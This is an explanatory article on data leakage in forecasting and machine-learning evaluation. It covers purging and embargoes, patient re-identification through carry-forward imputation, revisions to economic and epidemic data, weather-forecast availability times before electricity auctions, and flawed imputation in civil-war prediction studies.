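If a patient starts dialysis on 3 July, the training rows from 26 to 30 June are all labelled positive, although nobody knew on the evening of 1 July that they would be. The patient's test rows for 1 and 2 July are positive because of the same event, so a model that can identify the patient can reuse the training label. Identifying the patient is easy if nobody has taken blood since 25 June and carry-forward has put the same creatinine value in every row.

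The remedy is purging, which López de Prado (2017) defines in *The 7 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail* as deleting from the training data every observation whose label overlaps in time with a test label. In the example, this removes the rows from 25 to 30 June. Purging is still necessary even when the rows are in chronological order. If labels take H days to resolve, a prediction at time t can use only training rows with a date s such that s + H ≤ t.

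An embargo applies when some training data come after the test period. This happens in k-fold cross-validation, which divides the record into k parts and tests on each in turn while training on the rest. If July is the test month, purging also removes the rows from 1 to 6 August because their labels overlap with those of late July. The next few rows may still resemble the last test rows because inputs change slowly, so an embargo removes them too. López de Prado suggests that an embargo of about 1% of the record is often enough. For one year of daily data, this is about four days, 7 to 10 August.

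He sees no need for an embargo before the test period, but other researchers use the word for any gap between the training and test periods. *Marginal Calibration Masks Generator Differences in Held-Out Evaluation of Multivariate Time Series* (2026) uses 168-hour weather sequences and leaves a gap of 168 hours. Without the gap, a training sequence and a test sequence could share up to 167 hourly observations.

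The harm from later training data depends mostly on how close that data is to the test rows. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, showed this with 3,000 random returns that no model could predict. Each label was the sum of the next 20 returns, so the labels of adjacent rows shared 19 returns. The inputs were smoothed past returns, which made adjacent rows look alike. The model copied the label of the most similar training row.

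The correlation between predictions and outcomes should have been zero. It was 0.32 in a five-fold test that assigned rows at random, and 0.004 when each fold was a continuous block. Both tests trained on the same amount of future data. In another experiment, Li excluded training rows within a set distance of each test row. The false correlation fell from 0.340 with no exclusion to 0.134 with two steps excluded on each side and 0.012 with ten.

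Analysts with short records have a reason to train on later data anyway. Let α be the smallest share of the record that any training set contains, β the share that the tests cover, and Λ the share that serves as training data from after a test point. Li proves that

α + β ≤ 1 + Λ

In a strictly chronological design, Λ is zero, so if the tests cover 40% of the record, the smallest training set can contain at most 60% of it. Five-fold cross-validation trains on 80% of the record and tests on all of it, so Λ must be at least 0.8. Purging and an embargo make cross-validation safer when the series' dependence on its past values fades quickly. They don't help with drift, because a model trained on later data has learned from conditions that a real forecaster would not yet have seen.

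### Leakage without future inputs

A model can score too well even if every input was available at prediction time. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, studied how long lines of code last in 120 software projects. An early model that predicted whether a line would disappear within 90 days had an AUC of 0.92, which he did not believe. He then changed only the split, keeping the same model and lines.

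He scored the model by concordance, the share of pairs of lines that it ranks in the right order of survival. Concordance has the same scale as the AUC. The outcome was removal, meaning a line disappeared with its whole file or in an edit that deleted more than 20 lines of the file.

| How Gurov divided the lines | Concordance |
|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
| By removal event, with lines deleted together on the same side | 0.77 |
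| By directory, or by the commit that added the line | about 0.75 |
| Forward in time | 0.72 |

A commit is a set of changes that a programmer saves together. Lines from one commit share their surroundings and are often kept or deleted together, and splitting by file puts some of them in the training data and others in the test data. Keeping lines that were deleted together on the same side of the split removed only about half of the inflation, although Gurov first thought that shared deletions were the main cause.

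Comparing lines only within the same project did not remove the inflation, as concordance was still 0.71 with the file split, against 0.61 forward in time. The inflation also depended on the outcome. The file split added only about 0.06 for small local revisions, which are less likely to affect many lines at once.

The forward result of 0.72 was at the top of the range across five cut dates. Concordance for removal fell as low as 0.55, depending on which projects were deleting code at the time. A single chronological split can therefore misrepresent typical performance even if it is free of leakage.

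### Carry-forward and the identity of patients

Carry-forward uses no future values, so it would pass any check that only tests the fills for later data. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, shows that it can still inflate a score by making patients easier to recognise.

In an hourly intensive-care table, most laboratory values are missing from most rows. If a patient's last results were a creatinine of 1.37 and a platelet count of 184, carry-forward repeats both numbers in every row until the next blood test. Few other patients have the same combination. When a random split puts some of those rows in the training data and others in the test data, a model can use the two numbers to match the test rows to the training rows and reuse the outcome it learned.

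Hendel developed two tests that measure such signals before anyone trains a prediction model. Both use only units that had no recorded event, such as patients who never developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The identity test measures how well a classifier can tell whether two records belong to the same patient. The test pairs a starting record with one from the same patient 6 to 24 hours later, and with one from a different patient at the same hour of the stay as that later record. For each pair, the classifier receives both records and the differences between them, and predicts whether they come from one patient. It is trained on some patients and scored on others.

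In the timing test, a classifier predicts which of two records from the same patient came later. A high score means the records reveal how far the stay has progressed, even without an hour column.

If the records contain no signal, the expected AUC is exactly 0.5 in both tests. Swapping the two members of every matched pair turns each correct ranking into an incorrect one, so an AUC of A becomes 1 − A. Without a signal, the swap leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the expected AUC E satisfies E = 1 − E. This holds for any classifier that has not used the test labels.

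In data from 40,336 intensive-care stays, the identity AUC was 0.916 with missing values left blank and 0.993 with carry-forward. Patients are therefore fairly recognisable even without filled values. Counts of how often staff took each measurement in the last six hours gave an AUC of 0.879 on their own. Carry-forward barely changed the timing score.

Hendel repeated the test with the second patient drawn from the five patients most similar to the first, to check whether the high identity score meant only that the classifier could tell frail patients from robust ones. The score without fills fell to 0.790, but with carry-forward it was still 0.977, so the repeated values identify individuals as well as types of patient.

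### How much recognition inflated sepsis forecasts

To find out whether recognition affects a benchmark, Hendel trained models to predict the onset of sepsis within 12 hours. He scored two versions of each model on the same test hours. One version's training data included other, randomly chosen hours from the test patients, while the other's came only from different patients. Both versions had the same numbers of positive and negative training rows, so the amount of data does not explain the difference in their scores. The scores are averages over 200 repetitions.

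| Treatment of missing values | Identity AUC | Sepsis AUC, patients shared | Sepsis AUC, patients held out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left blank | 0.916 | 0.724 | 0.694 | 0.031 |
| Training average | 0.914 | 0.725 | 0.693 | 0.032 |
| Carry-forward for up to six hours | 0.946 | 0.816 | 0.706 | 0.110 |
| Regression on current and earlier values | 0.978 | 0.808 | 0.734 | 0.074 |
| Carry-forward without limit | 0.993 | 0.887 | 0.740 | 0.147 |

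The differences come from unrounded scores.

Unlimited carry-forward beats leaving values blank by 0.163 when the random split lets training and test sets share patients, but by only 0.046 when patients are held out. Carry-forward still helps with new patients, presumably because the last known result is informative, but the random split makes the benefit look more than three times as large.

The split can also change which method looks best. With shared patients, six-hour carry-forward and the regression fill score about the same, at 0.816 and 0.808. With patients held out, the regression fill scores 0.028 higher. A developer who used the random split to choose between them could easily pick the method that works worse on new patients.

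Hendel found a similar pattern in a second dataset of 12,000 intensive-care stays, where the outcome was death in hospital. Carry-forward raised the identity AUC from 0.974 to 0.998. Its advantage over blank values was 0.150 when the training and test sets shared patients and 0.068 when they did not. The outcome is different from the first dataset's, but the test is only partly independent because one of the hospital systems behind the first dataset also supplied the second.

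### A chronological control

A hospital could properly use a patient's earlier hours to predict later ones. Hendel tested this by splitting each test patient's sampled hours in the middle and testing only on hours from the cut onward. Earlier hours could enter the training data only if their 12-hour outcome was known by the cut, which follows the same principle as purging.

Under these conditions, sharing patients no longer raised the score, with differences of −0.007 for unlimited carry-forward and −0.004 for blank values. Dividing the hours at random under the same follow-up rules still gave differences of 0.151 and 0.034. The patients were just as recognisable in both cases, so a high identity score does not by itself inflate a forecast's score.

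The control is limited because only 805 of the 1,305 test patients had any usable training hours, and all of those hours were negative. Patients with test hours after the cut had not developed sepsis before it, so recognising a patient could reveal only that sepsis had not started yet. Earlier records might be more useful in a task where a patient can have the same event several times.

### The hour of stay as a baseline

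The timing test pointed to a different weakness in the sepsis task. The test's AUC in the intensive-care records was 0.718, and it was still 0.697 when Hendel took the second record from a different patient, so most of the signal was common to all patients. Patients' records change in similar ways as a stay goes on, including in how often staff take measurements.

A sepsis model trained on only the hour of stay and the measurement counts had an AUC of 0.761 on held-out patients. Adding the raw clinical values raised this to 0.779. A model that used only the hour had an AUC of 0.728, close to the 0.732 of a model that used unlimited carry-forward and measurement counts but not the hour.

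None of this is leakage, because a forecaster knows the hour and the counts at the prediction time, but it does change what the score means. A model without any blood test or vital sign readings does nearly as well as the model with an AUC of 0.779, so that AUC does not by itself show that a model can detect early signs of sepsis in those readings.

### A calendar split does not hold out units

A chronological split can still allow recognition, because most units in a long-running record exist before and after the cut. Hendel placed a cut after the first 80% of the record in two other datasets and found that 95% of hard drives and 75% of mortgages had rows on both sides.

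In these datasets, the model had to distinguish records of units that had an event, such as a drive failure, from records of units that did not. Allowing the same units on both sides of the calendar cut raised the AUC by 0.041 for drives and 0.043 for mortgages. With a wide gap between the training and test periods, the difference was still 0.032 for mortgages and 0.019 for drives, although the range across repetitions for drives included zero.

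Unresolved labels may explain part of this. Every record of a drive that eventually failed counted as positive, so if a drive failed after the cut, its earlier records had a label that nobody could have known at the end of the training period. The chronological control for sepsis excluded such labels, and the benefit of sharing patients disappeared.

### What the identity and timing tests can show

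Hendel presents the two tests as a way to find features and preparation steps that need a closer look. They do not predict how large the inflation will be. In the experiment on distinguishing units with and without events, ship records had an identity AUC of 0.955, and sharing ships raised the prediction score by 0.019. Intensive-care records with six-hour carry-forward had a slightly lower identity AUC of 0.946, but sharing patients raised the score by 0.057.

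A result near 0.5 means only that this classifier found little signal in these features over this time range, so it does not rule out leakage in the benchmark. For example, the timing AUC was 0.525 for hard drive records less than a month apart, but 0.734 for records three to six months apart. The tests also miss some kinds of leakage entirely, such as choosing a model by its score on the test data.

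The intended use should therefore determine the split, whatever the tests show. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, add that repeating a test cannot correct the wrong choice of unit. A study with 600 brain recordings from 30 people has only 30 independent cases for a claim about new people. Many random splits of the 600 recordings may give almost identical scores, all of them too high.

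### When shared units are legitimate

The training and test sets can legitimately share units when the model will be used on those same units and its training data stop at the prediction time. A company that monitors its own hard drives can use each drive's history to predict that drive's next failure. If it sells the model to another company, it needs to test the model on drives that are absent from the training data.

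Some researchers dispute that a tool for new patients always needs a patient-held-out test. In his signed section of *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), Max Little argues that each person's clinical measurements often form a distinct cluster. Holding out a person then removes part of the pattern the model needs to learn, so the test may make the model look worse than it is, especially in a small study.

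He also points out that holding out patients does not remove other misleading signals. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the sick ones, a model can learn to recognise age and still do well on new people from the same study.

Gaël Varoquaux agrees that changing the test does not fix the model, but argues that a tool for new patients needs a test on new patients. This is the stronger position for a benchmark. If people differ so much that a model fails on someone outside its training data, it will also fail on new patients in the clinic, and the score should reflect that.

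Either way, Little makes a useful recommendation to run both kinds of split and look for the cause if the scores differ. On the sepsis data, the scores would have differed by 0.147 with carry-forward and only 0.031 with blank values, even though neither treatment uses a future reading.

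## When a recorded value first became available

A finished record can include a value that was missing when the forecaster made the prediction. In the dialysis example, the creatinine reading of 1.8 for 4 March arrived a day late, but an analyst who opens the table in June sees it under 4 March and has no gap to fill. Checking the rule for filling gaps would not reveal a leak, nor would checking that every input describes a day no later than the prediction.

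Corrections have a similar effect. If the laboratory had reported 1.3 on 5 March and corrected it to 1.8 on 9 March, the June table would show only 1.8, although the ward had worked with 1.3 for four days.

### Three times for one value

| Time | In the example with a correction |
|---|---|
| The time the value describes | 4 March |
| Publication time, when the first version became available | 5 March |
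| Finalisation time, after which the value no longer changed | 9 March |

When values change, each version has its own availability time. The 1.3 became available on 5 March and the 1.8 on 9 March. Let x_v(s) be version v of the value for day s, and a(s, v) the availability time of that version. A prediction at time t should use

x(s, t) = x_v(s), where v is the latest version with a(s, v) ≤ t

If no version meets the condition, the forecaster had a gap at time t, whatever the archive contains now.

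Some databases record when each version of a value became available. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes one that stores, for every observation, both the day the events happened and the day the database issued that version. It returns the latest version by default, so researchers have to request older ones. Many of its outside sources keep no convenient public record of their own revisions.

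### Successive versions of economic statistics

Economists met this problem early because governments revise their statistics for years. Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, assembled quarterly snapshots of US data, called vintages, each showing the figures as they stood at the time. The revisions can be large. Stark and Croushore (2001), in *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, report that output growth for the first quarter of 1977 was 5.2% in the first release, 9.6% in the February 1981 vintage and 5.0% in the May 2000 vintage.

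They use a simple model to show when revisions matter. Suppose the forecast for the next quarter is μ + φ₁y₁ + φ₂y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are the last two values. If the statistical office later revises those values by r₁ and r₂, a forecast from the revised data differs from the original by

φ₁r₁ + φ₂r₂

The coefficients φ are larger when a series is persistent, meaning high values tend to follow high values. Inflation is more persistent than output growth, so revisions should affect inflation forecasts more.

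Their results for 1965 to 1999 fit this. For inflation, the typical error (root-mean-square) was 1.73 percentage points with the data available at the time and 1.35 with the latest data. For output growth, the two errors were almost the same, at 3.61 and 3.63. The tests also measured these errors against different versions of the true outcome, so the inputs may not explain the whole difference for inflation.

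Stark and Croushore illustrate the danger with an invented analyst, Frank Forecaster, who unknowingly compares two identical models. The rival model's inflation forecasts for 1975 to 1979 used the data available at the time and had a reported error of 1.90. Frank tests his own model on the latest data for the same years, gets an error of 1.53, and wrongly concludes that his model is better.

Which version of a value counts as the true outcome is a separate choice. *MACROCAST* (2026), which presents a forecasting model for economic data, scores forecasts against the version released about six months after the target date. This avoids both the noisy first release and redefinitions made decades later. Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, notes that waiting for a later version also delays when training labels become available.

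Revised data do not always make a model look more accurate. *Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026) compared eight models of US consumer price inflation and found mostly small differences in accuracy between real-time and revised inputs. Consumer price inflation is revised very little after publication, and the differences between first and latest figures have a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

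They also found that one model relied heavily on a second inflation measure only when it had revised data, but this finding is less secure. They report revisions of up to 11 percentage points in that measure's annual rate, which is implausible for a price index. Calculating growth from two index levels with different base years would produce such jumps. Ahmed's rule that both figures used to calculate a growth rate must come from the same version prevents this error.

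### Revised data in epidemic forecasting

A recent AI result shows how data revisions can account for an apparent advance. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün and colleagues (2025) presented a Google system that uses language models to write and improve forecasting programs. They tested it on past COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories. Its average error over the 2024/25 season was 11% lower than that of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ensemble, which combines forecasts from many expert teams.

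The comparison between the CDC ensemble and the AI system was unequal because the ensemble forecast from the data available each week, while the AI system received the corrected data. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) sorted the forecasts by how much the last available data point later changed.

| Later change in the last data point | AI system's error divided by the ensemble's |
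|---|---|
| At most 1% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

The AI system had no advantage where revisions hardly changed the data. The nine combinations of place and week with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of the total difference. Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains nearly all of the gain.

The system may still have been good, since it matched a strong ensemble where revisions were negligible. A substantially changed version later submitted forecasts in real time during the 2025/26 season and led the rankings for all three diseases in the test. Unlike the earlier score, the real-time scores could establish that lead, because future data did not yet exist when the forecasts were submitted.

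Revisions can also change which model looks best. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, found that using finalised data made average performance look up to 10% better. Two indicators from medical insurance claims gave similar forecasts with finalised data, but the one with smaller revisions did better with the versions available at the time.

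### Weather forecasts before an electricity auction

Even when an archive keeps every forecast, a researcher can select the wrong one and be misled. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (Alfalah, 2026) uses the timestamps of 128,656 forecast runs from 2022 to 2026 to measure how often this happens. A commercial vendor produced the runs from ten weather-model configurations to predict wind power, solar power and electricity demand in Great Britain.

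The forecasts matter to traders in two auctions for the next day's electricity, which close at 09:50 and 17:30 UK time. To test a price model on past auctions, a researcher has to reconstruct which forecasts a trader had at each closing time.

Each run is labeled with its issue time, the hour when the weather model started, such as 06:00 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The vendor typically publishes the run 2.8 to 6.7 hours later, depending on the configuration, then keeps updating it for up to another 2.7 hours as more of the model's output arrives. To check the recorded publication times, Alfalah queried the vendor's system every minute for one evening. Three new runs appeared between 1 and 36 seconds after their recorded times.

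For a run r, let i(r) be its issue time, p(r) its publication time and q(r) its finalisation time. Let c be the auction's true closing time and m the time a trader needs to process a forecast and submit orders. Alfalah compares three rules for choosing a run.

| Rule | Run it selects |
|---|---|
| Naive | The run with the latest i(r) such that i(r) ≤ c′ |
| Publication | The run with the latest i(r) such that p(r) ≤ c − m |
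| Finalisation | The run with the latest i(r) such that q(r) ≤ c − m |

The naive rule uses the obvious query, "the latest run issued before the auction". It treats the time a weather model run starts as the time its forecast became available, and it sets c′ to the closing time without adjusting for the summer clock change.

The publication rule selects only runs that a trader could have had, but the archive keeps just the final values of each run, which may differ from the values the trader saw. The finalisation rule avoids this problem by requiring that the run had already stopped changing. However, it can reject a run that a trader would have used, because the values for the delivery day may have stopped changing before the rest of the run did.

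### One summer morning

In summer, 09:50 UK time is 08:50 UTC. With typical delays for the German weather service's ICON model and the American GFS model, these runs are available that morning (all times in UTC):

| Run | Issued | Published | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICON, midnight | 00:00 | 02:46 | 03:40 |
| ICON, morning | 06:00 | 08:46 | 09:40 |
| GFS, midnight | 00:00 | 03:33 | 05:13 |
| GFS, morning | 06:00 | 09:33 | 11:13 |

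The naive rule selects the morning runs of both GFS and ICON. For GFS this is clear leakage, because the run came out 43 minutes after the auction closed. ICON's morning run came out four minutes before the close, but its archived values include changes made up to 50 minutes after the close.

With no margin, the publication rule picks the morning run for ICON and the midnight run for GFS. If the trader needs 15 minutes to act, it picks the midnight run for both models. The finalisation rule picks the midnight run for both in either case.

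A difference of a few minutes can therefore make the input six hours older. If a model runs every C hours and each run takes d hours to become available, the selected run is at least m + d but less than m + d + C hours old at closing time.

### Why a winter audit would pass

For six of the ten configurations, the naive rule picked a run that had not yet been published on more than 99% of delivery days at one auction or the other. Which auction was affected depended on the model's schedule relative to the closing time. The forecast variable made almost no difference, because the vendor publishes wind, solar and demand forecasts from the same weather-model runs.

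For GFS at the morning auction, the naive rule selected an unpublished run on 0.6% of winter days and 99.8% of summer days. The morning run is published at about 09:33 UTC all year. The auction closes 17 minutes later in winter, at 09:50 UTC, but the clock change moves the close to 08:50 UTC in summer. An auditor who checked publication times only from November to February would find almost nothing wrong, but would find a problem if she also checked finalisation times, because the winter run is still changing when the auction closes.

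Using publication times does not help if the researcher gets the closing time wrong. When Alfalah applied the publication rule with the close fixed at 09:50 UTC all year, the rule selected an unpublished GFS run on 98.9% of summer days.

### Delays that change after an audit

An audit can also go out of date. ICON's morning run typically took 2.68 hours to appear in late 2021 and 3.20 hours in the second half of 2026. It has to appear within 2.83 hours to be available at the summer close. The naive rule therefore usually avoided using unpublished ICON runs in the earlier summers, but in 2026, with the rule and the code unchanged, it used them on almost every summer day.

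The European weather centre's noon run, by contrast, became available earlier over time. Before 2025 it came out at about 17:47 UTC, too late for the afternoon auction in any season. It then began to arrive before the winter close at 17:30 UTC. For this model, the naive rule leaked on 57% of winter days over the whole period, but that average doesn't represent the rate in either the earlier or the later years.

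The age of a model's inputs can drift even in a dataset that contains no unpublished forecast runs. Under the publication rule, the ICON forecast for the summer morning auction was about 2.8 hours old from 2022 to 2025 and about 8.8 hours old in 2026. A model trained on the earlier years would receive older forecasts in 2026, and its accuracy might fall.

From June to August 2024, 81% to 100% of the European centre's runs had no recorded finalisation time. Alfalah treats these runs as never final, so the finalisation rule uses runs that are several days old instead.

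### When leaked inputs are less accurate

Alfalah also compared the forecasts with what actually happened, for deliveries from January 2024 to May 2026. He defines the apparent gain from the naive rule as

G = (E_rule − E_naive) / E_rule

where E is the mean absolute error of the forecasts each rule selects. A positive G means that the naive rule makes the inputs look more accurate. These are some of the results against the finalisation rule.

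| Forecast | Auction | Weather model | G, all days | G, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | Morning | GFS | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Wind | Morning | ICON | 0.0% | −0.2% |
| Solar | Morning | GFS | 0.6% | −0.3% |
| Demand | Morning | GFS | 17.9% | 24.0% |
| Demand | Morning | ICON | 13.5% | 24.2% |
| Demand | Afternoon | GFS | −4.6% | −8.6% |

Across all the combinations tested, G ranged from about −9% to +24%. Six hours of extra forecast age can't explain the 18% difference for demand, because a demand forecast that is a whole day older is only 1.5% to 3% less accurate.

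The leak's effect depends on which run each rule picks, because accuracy varies with the hour of the run. Demand forecasts based on the GFS weather model and issued the day before delivery had average errors of 920 MW for the midnight run, 751 MW for 06:00, 787 MW for noon and 851 MW for 18:00. At the morning auction, the naive rule picks the 06:00 run and the finalisation rule picks the midnight run, so the leaked input's error is 18% lower ((920 − 751)/920). At the afternoon auction in summer, the naive rule picks the noon run and the finalisation rule picks the more accurate 06:00 run, so the leaked input is worse. The same daily pattern appears with all three weather models that Alfalah compared, which suggests that it comes from the vendor's processing of demand forecasts, but he did not establish the cause.

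The two summer figures of about 24% also mean different things. The GFS run was unpublished at the close on nearly every summer day, so its gain comes from forecasts that no trader had. The ICON run had usually come out just before the close, and a trader who needed no margin could have used some version of it. Part of the ICON figure is therefore due to the strict finalisation rule.

Alfalah did not train a price model on either set of inputs, so these figures don't measure how much leakage would inflate a benchmark score. They do show that an auditor cannot infer the size, or even the direction, of the effect on a score from the number of leaked inputs. For ICON wind forecasts, the two rules chose different runs on 99.8% of summer days, but the accuracy was practically the same.

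### Dates that conceal later data

A value with a single date can be based on observations from a longer period. Weather researchers often use reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather by combining a model with observations from a window of time. According to *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023), the noon state in the ERA5 reanalysis uses observations from 09:00 to 21:00 UTC, while the equivalent window for the European centre's operational forecasts ends at 15:00. A model that starts from the reanalysis therefore has the benefit of observations from six hours beyond the end of the operational window.

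*GraphCast* (2022), which introduced a machine-learning weather model, started its test forecasts at 06:00 and 18:00 UTC. At those times, the inputs to both the model and the system it was compared with include observations from the following three hours. This makes the comparison fair, although neither forecast could have been issued at its stated start time.

Benchmark labels can have the same problem when models receive past labels as inputs. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which a model predicts, for example, how a Reddit user's posts will be spread over different forums. According to the documentation, each label covers the week after its date. The paper reports that each label in the Reddit data actually covers a single day, five days after its date. The label is complete six days after its date, but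 the model receives it in time for the prediction one day after that date.

The simplest method repeats the latest label it has received. When Wang and colleagues held each label back until it was complete, this method lost 13% to 17% of its score on the three datasets with daily labels. Models that used past labels had beaten models that used the raw interactions. After the correction, that advantage nearly vanished on two datasets and reversed on the third.

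Comparing the labels with the raw events revealed the period the labels actually covered. A label can exist only for a user who was active in that period, so the matching day was the one on which every labelled user had at least one event. An auditor can therefore sometimes work out an undocumented availability time, provided the underlying events survive with correct dates.

### What an archive cannot give back

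A selection rule cannot recover earlier versions of the data if nobody kept them. Alfalah's forecast archive identifies the run a trader could have had, but it does not record the values that run contained before it was final. How much those values changed is unknown, and so is the effect of the changes on any score.

The archive kept only the latest figures for actual generation and demand. Alfalah downloaded the same period on 1 June and 7 October 2026 and compared the copies. Wind generation figures had changed on each of the 32 days before the first download, by a median of 0.9% among the values that changed. Older values were the same in both copies. The June copy already included revisions made in the first hours after publication, so the comparison gives only a lower bound on how much the figures were revised.

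Hospital diagnosis codes, which staff finalise after discharge, are a more serious case. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted death in hospital using only the codes for the same stay and reached an AUC of 0.971 to 0.976. The most informative codes included brain death and palliative care. Of 92 published studies that used the same family of databases to predict an outcome of the current stay, 37 used diagnosis codes from that stay, despite warnings in the databases' documentation.

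The score inflation in those 37 studies is hard to calculate. Some diagnoses, such as a broken leg, are known on arrival, and a fair test would keep them. But the databases hold only the final list of diagnosis codes, with no record of when each one was added or changed. Removing all the codes removes the leakage, but it also removes diagnoses that doctors already knew at the time of prediction, so the resulting score is for a different model.

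Adding a typical delay to each date is an imperfect substitute for a recorded availability time. *ReGKG-2025* (2026) reconstructs about two and a half weeks missing from a large archive of news data. In the original archive, records with a known publication time entered a median of 129 minutes after publication, with the middle half of the delays running from 57 to 240 minutes. A fixed delay cannot reproduce that variation. The reconstructed records carry publication times with no delay added, so they are useful for studying the news of those weeks but do not show what a forecaster could have read at a given hour.

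Ahmed points out that a series can enter an archive of versions after many revisions, so the earliest stored value may not be the first one published. A researcher who treats that value as the first release gives the model revised data labeled as real-time data.

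## How much leakage from imputation changes results

Published measurements of the effect of imputation leakage differ by a factor of hundreds. In research on civil wars, correcting the imputation lowered one model's AUC from 0.95 to 0.64 and erased its reported advantage over simpler models. In a controlled experiment on standard datasets, including the test data in the imputation changed the AUC by about 0.001. These results are compatible because the civil war imputation used the outcome and produced values that differed from row to row, while the experiment filled the missing values in each column with a single number.

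### The civil war finding

To predict the start of civil wars, political scientists have long used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Between 2016 and 2019, several papers reported much better results from more complex models, such as the random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers on civil war prediction, published between January 2016 and May 2021, that held out test data and shared their full code and data. Four of them contained leakage, and those four were the only ones to report that complex models outperformed logistic regression. Readers could not have found the errors from the papers alone.

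Three of the four relied on the same faulty imputation. David Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) trained a random forest on existing yearly records of countries and tested it on a separate set of 896 records, 19 of which marked the start of a war. They filled the gaps in both sets together with rfImpute, a function that uses a random forest to estimate missing values. The paper did not mention that more than 95% of the values in the test set were missing. The test set had no values for 70 of the model's 90 variables.

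The imputation also used the outcome as a predictor. It estimated from the training data how each variable differed between war and peace, then filled in missing test values using those differences and the actual test outcomes.

Kapoor and Narayanan show the effect of imputation on agricultural exports as a share of a country's economy, the most important variable in the random forest. The values for war and peace overlapped considerably in the original data, but the imputed values did not overlap at all. The imputed values for peace clustered around nearly the same number in the training and test sets, so a random forest could learn to predict peace for values in that narrow range. Logistic regression cannot learn such a rule because its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as a variable increases.

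For the corrected test, Kapoor and Narayanan fitted a different imputation method on the training data alone. They could not keep rfImpute because it needs some recorded values for every variable. The drop in the score therefore reflects the change of method as well as the removal of the leak. The new method also has faults, such as giving a country's share of rough terrain a different value each year. Kapoor and Narayanan caution that a test set with 95% of its values missing is a poor test even without leakage.

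### Later papers that reused the filled data

Muchlinski's team published the filled version of their training data, and two later papers used it in place of the original. Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) split it by date, with the test period starting in 1988. Wang (2019) used cross-validation with random folds. Neither paper used the nearly empty test set. In the original data, 17.4% of all values were missing, including about half the values for agricultural exports.

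Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the original data and filled in missing values in the training and test sets separately. The table gives the AUCs from their reruns. Each logistic regression is named after the researchers who chose its variables.

| Paper | Model | With leakage | Corrected | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | Random forest | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| | Logistic regression (Fearon and Laitin) | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
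| | Logistic regression (Collier and Hoeffler) | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| | Logistic regression (Hegre and Sambanis) | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | Their random forest | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| | Muchlinski's random forest | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| | Logistic regression (Fearon and Laitin) | 0.77 | 0.79 | −0.02 |
| Wang | AdaBoost | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
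| | Muchlinski's random forest | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| | Logistic regression (Fearon and Laitin) | 0.76 | 0.77 | −0.01 |
| | Logistic regression (Collier and Hoeffler) | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| | Logistic regression (Hegre and Sambanis) | 0.80 | 0.81 | −0.01 |

AdaBoost and gradient-boosted trees also combine many decision trees. After correction, no complex model beats the best logistic regression by more than 0.01.

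The leak helped logistic regression considerably on the nearly empty test set but very little in the other two papers, where it mostly helped the complex models. Because the leak helps some models more than others, it can change their ranking as well as raise their scores.

The corrected scores for the two later papers may still be too high. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that filling in missing values for a whole test set at once uses information that a forecaster would lack if records arrived one at a time. The imputation probably also used the test outcomes, because the function rfImpute requires a known outcome for every row, even when it is run on the test part alone. The scores may have fallen anyway because separate filling no longer gave peaceful years the same values in the training and test parts.

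The filled dataset had another unexplained fault. In 777 rows, it had "peace" where the original had no recorded outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan could not trace the cause because Muchlinski's team had not shared its imputation code.

The test set contains only 19 wars, so a standard approximation puts the 95% margin around the corrected 0.64 at about ±0.14. This is too wide to establish that logistic regression is better, but the published evidence for the random forest's advantage no longer holds. On their Princeton University website, Kapoor and Narayanan similarly say that a reproducibility failure does not prove a claim wrong.

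### Replies and other errors

Neunhoeffer and Sternberg had already criticised the 2016 paper on different grounds in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It* (2019), using it to illustrate the danger of tuning a model and estimating its error with the same cross-validation. Wang's paper was also a critique, but it reused the data and so repeated the imputation error.

Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues replied to both critiques in 2019 in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*. They acknowledged two significant errors but maintained that their substantive conclusions held. Their reply predates Kapoor and Narayanan's finding. The imputation error was in both the original code and the revised code that accompanied the reply. Kapoor and Narayanan thank Muchlinski and Wang for responding to drafts of their paper but do not say whether Muchlinski and Wang accepted the correction.

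In the fourth paper, by Aaron Kaufman and colleagues (2019), the leakage came from the input variables instead. Some of them measured the outcome itself, such as the number of civil wars in progress according to a different dataset. Removing these variables, and using the previous year's values for others that a war could affect, lowered AdaBoost's accuracy from 99.0% to 97.4%. Repeating the previous year's outcome is right 97.5% of the time. The paper had compared its models with a weaker rule that always predicts peace, which is right 86.1% of the time.

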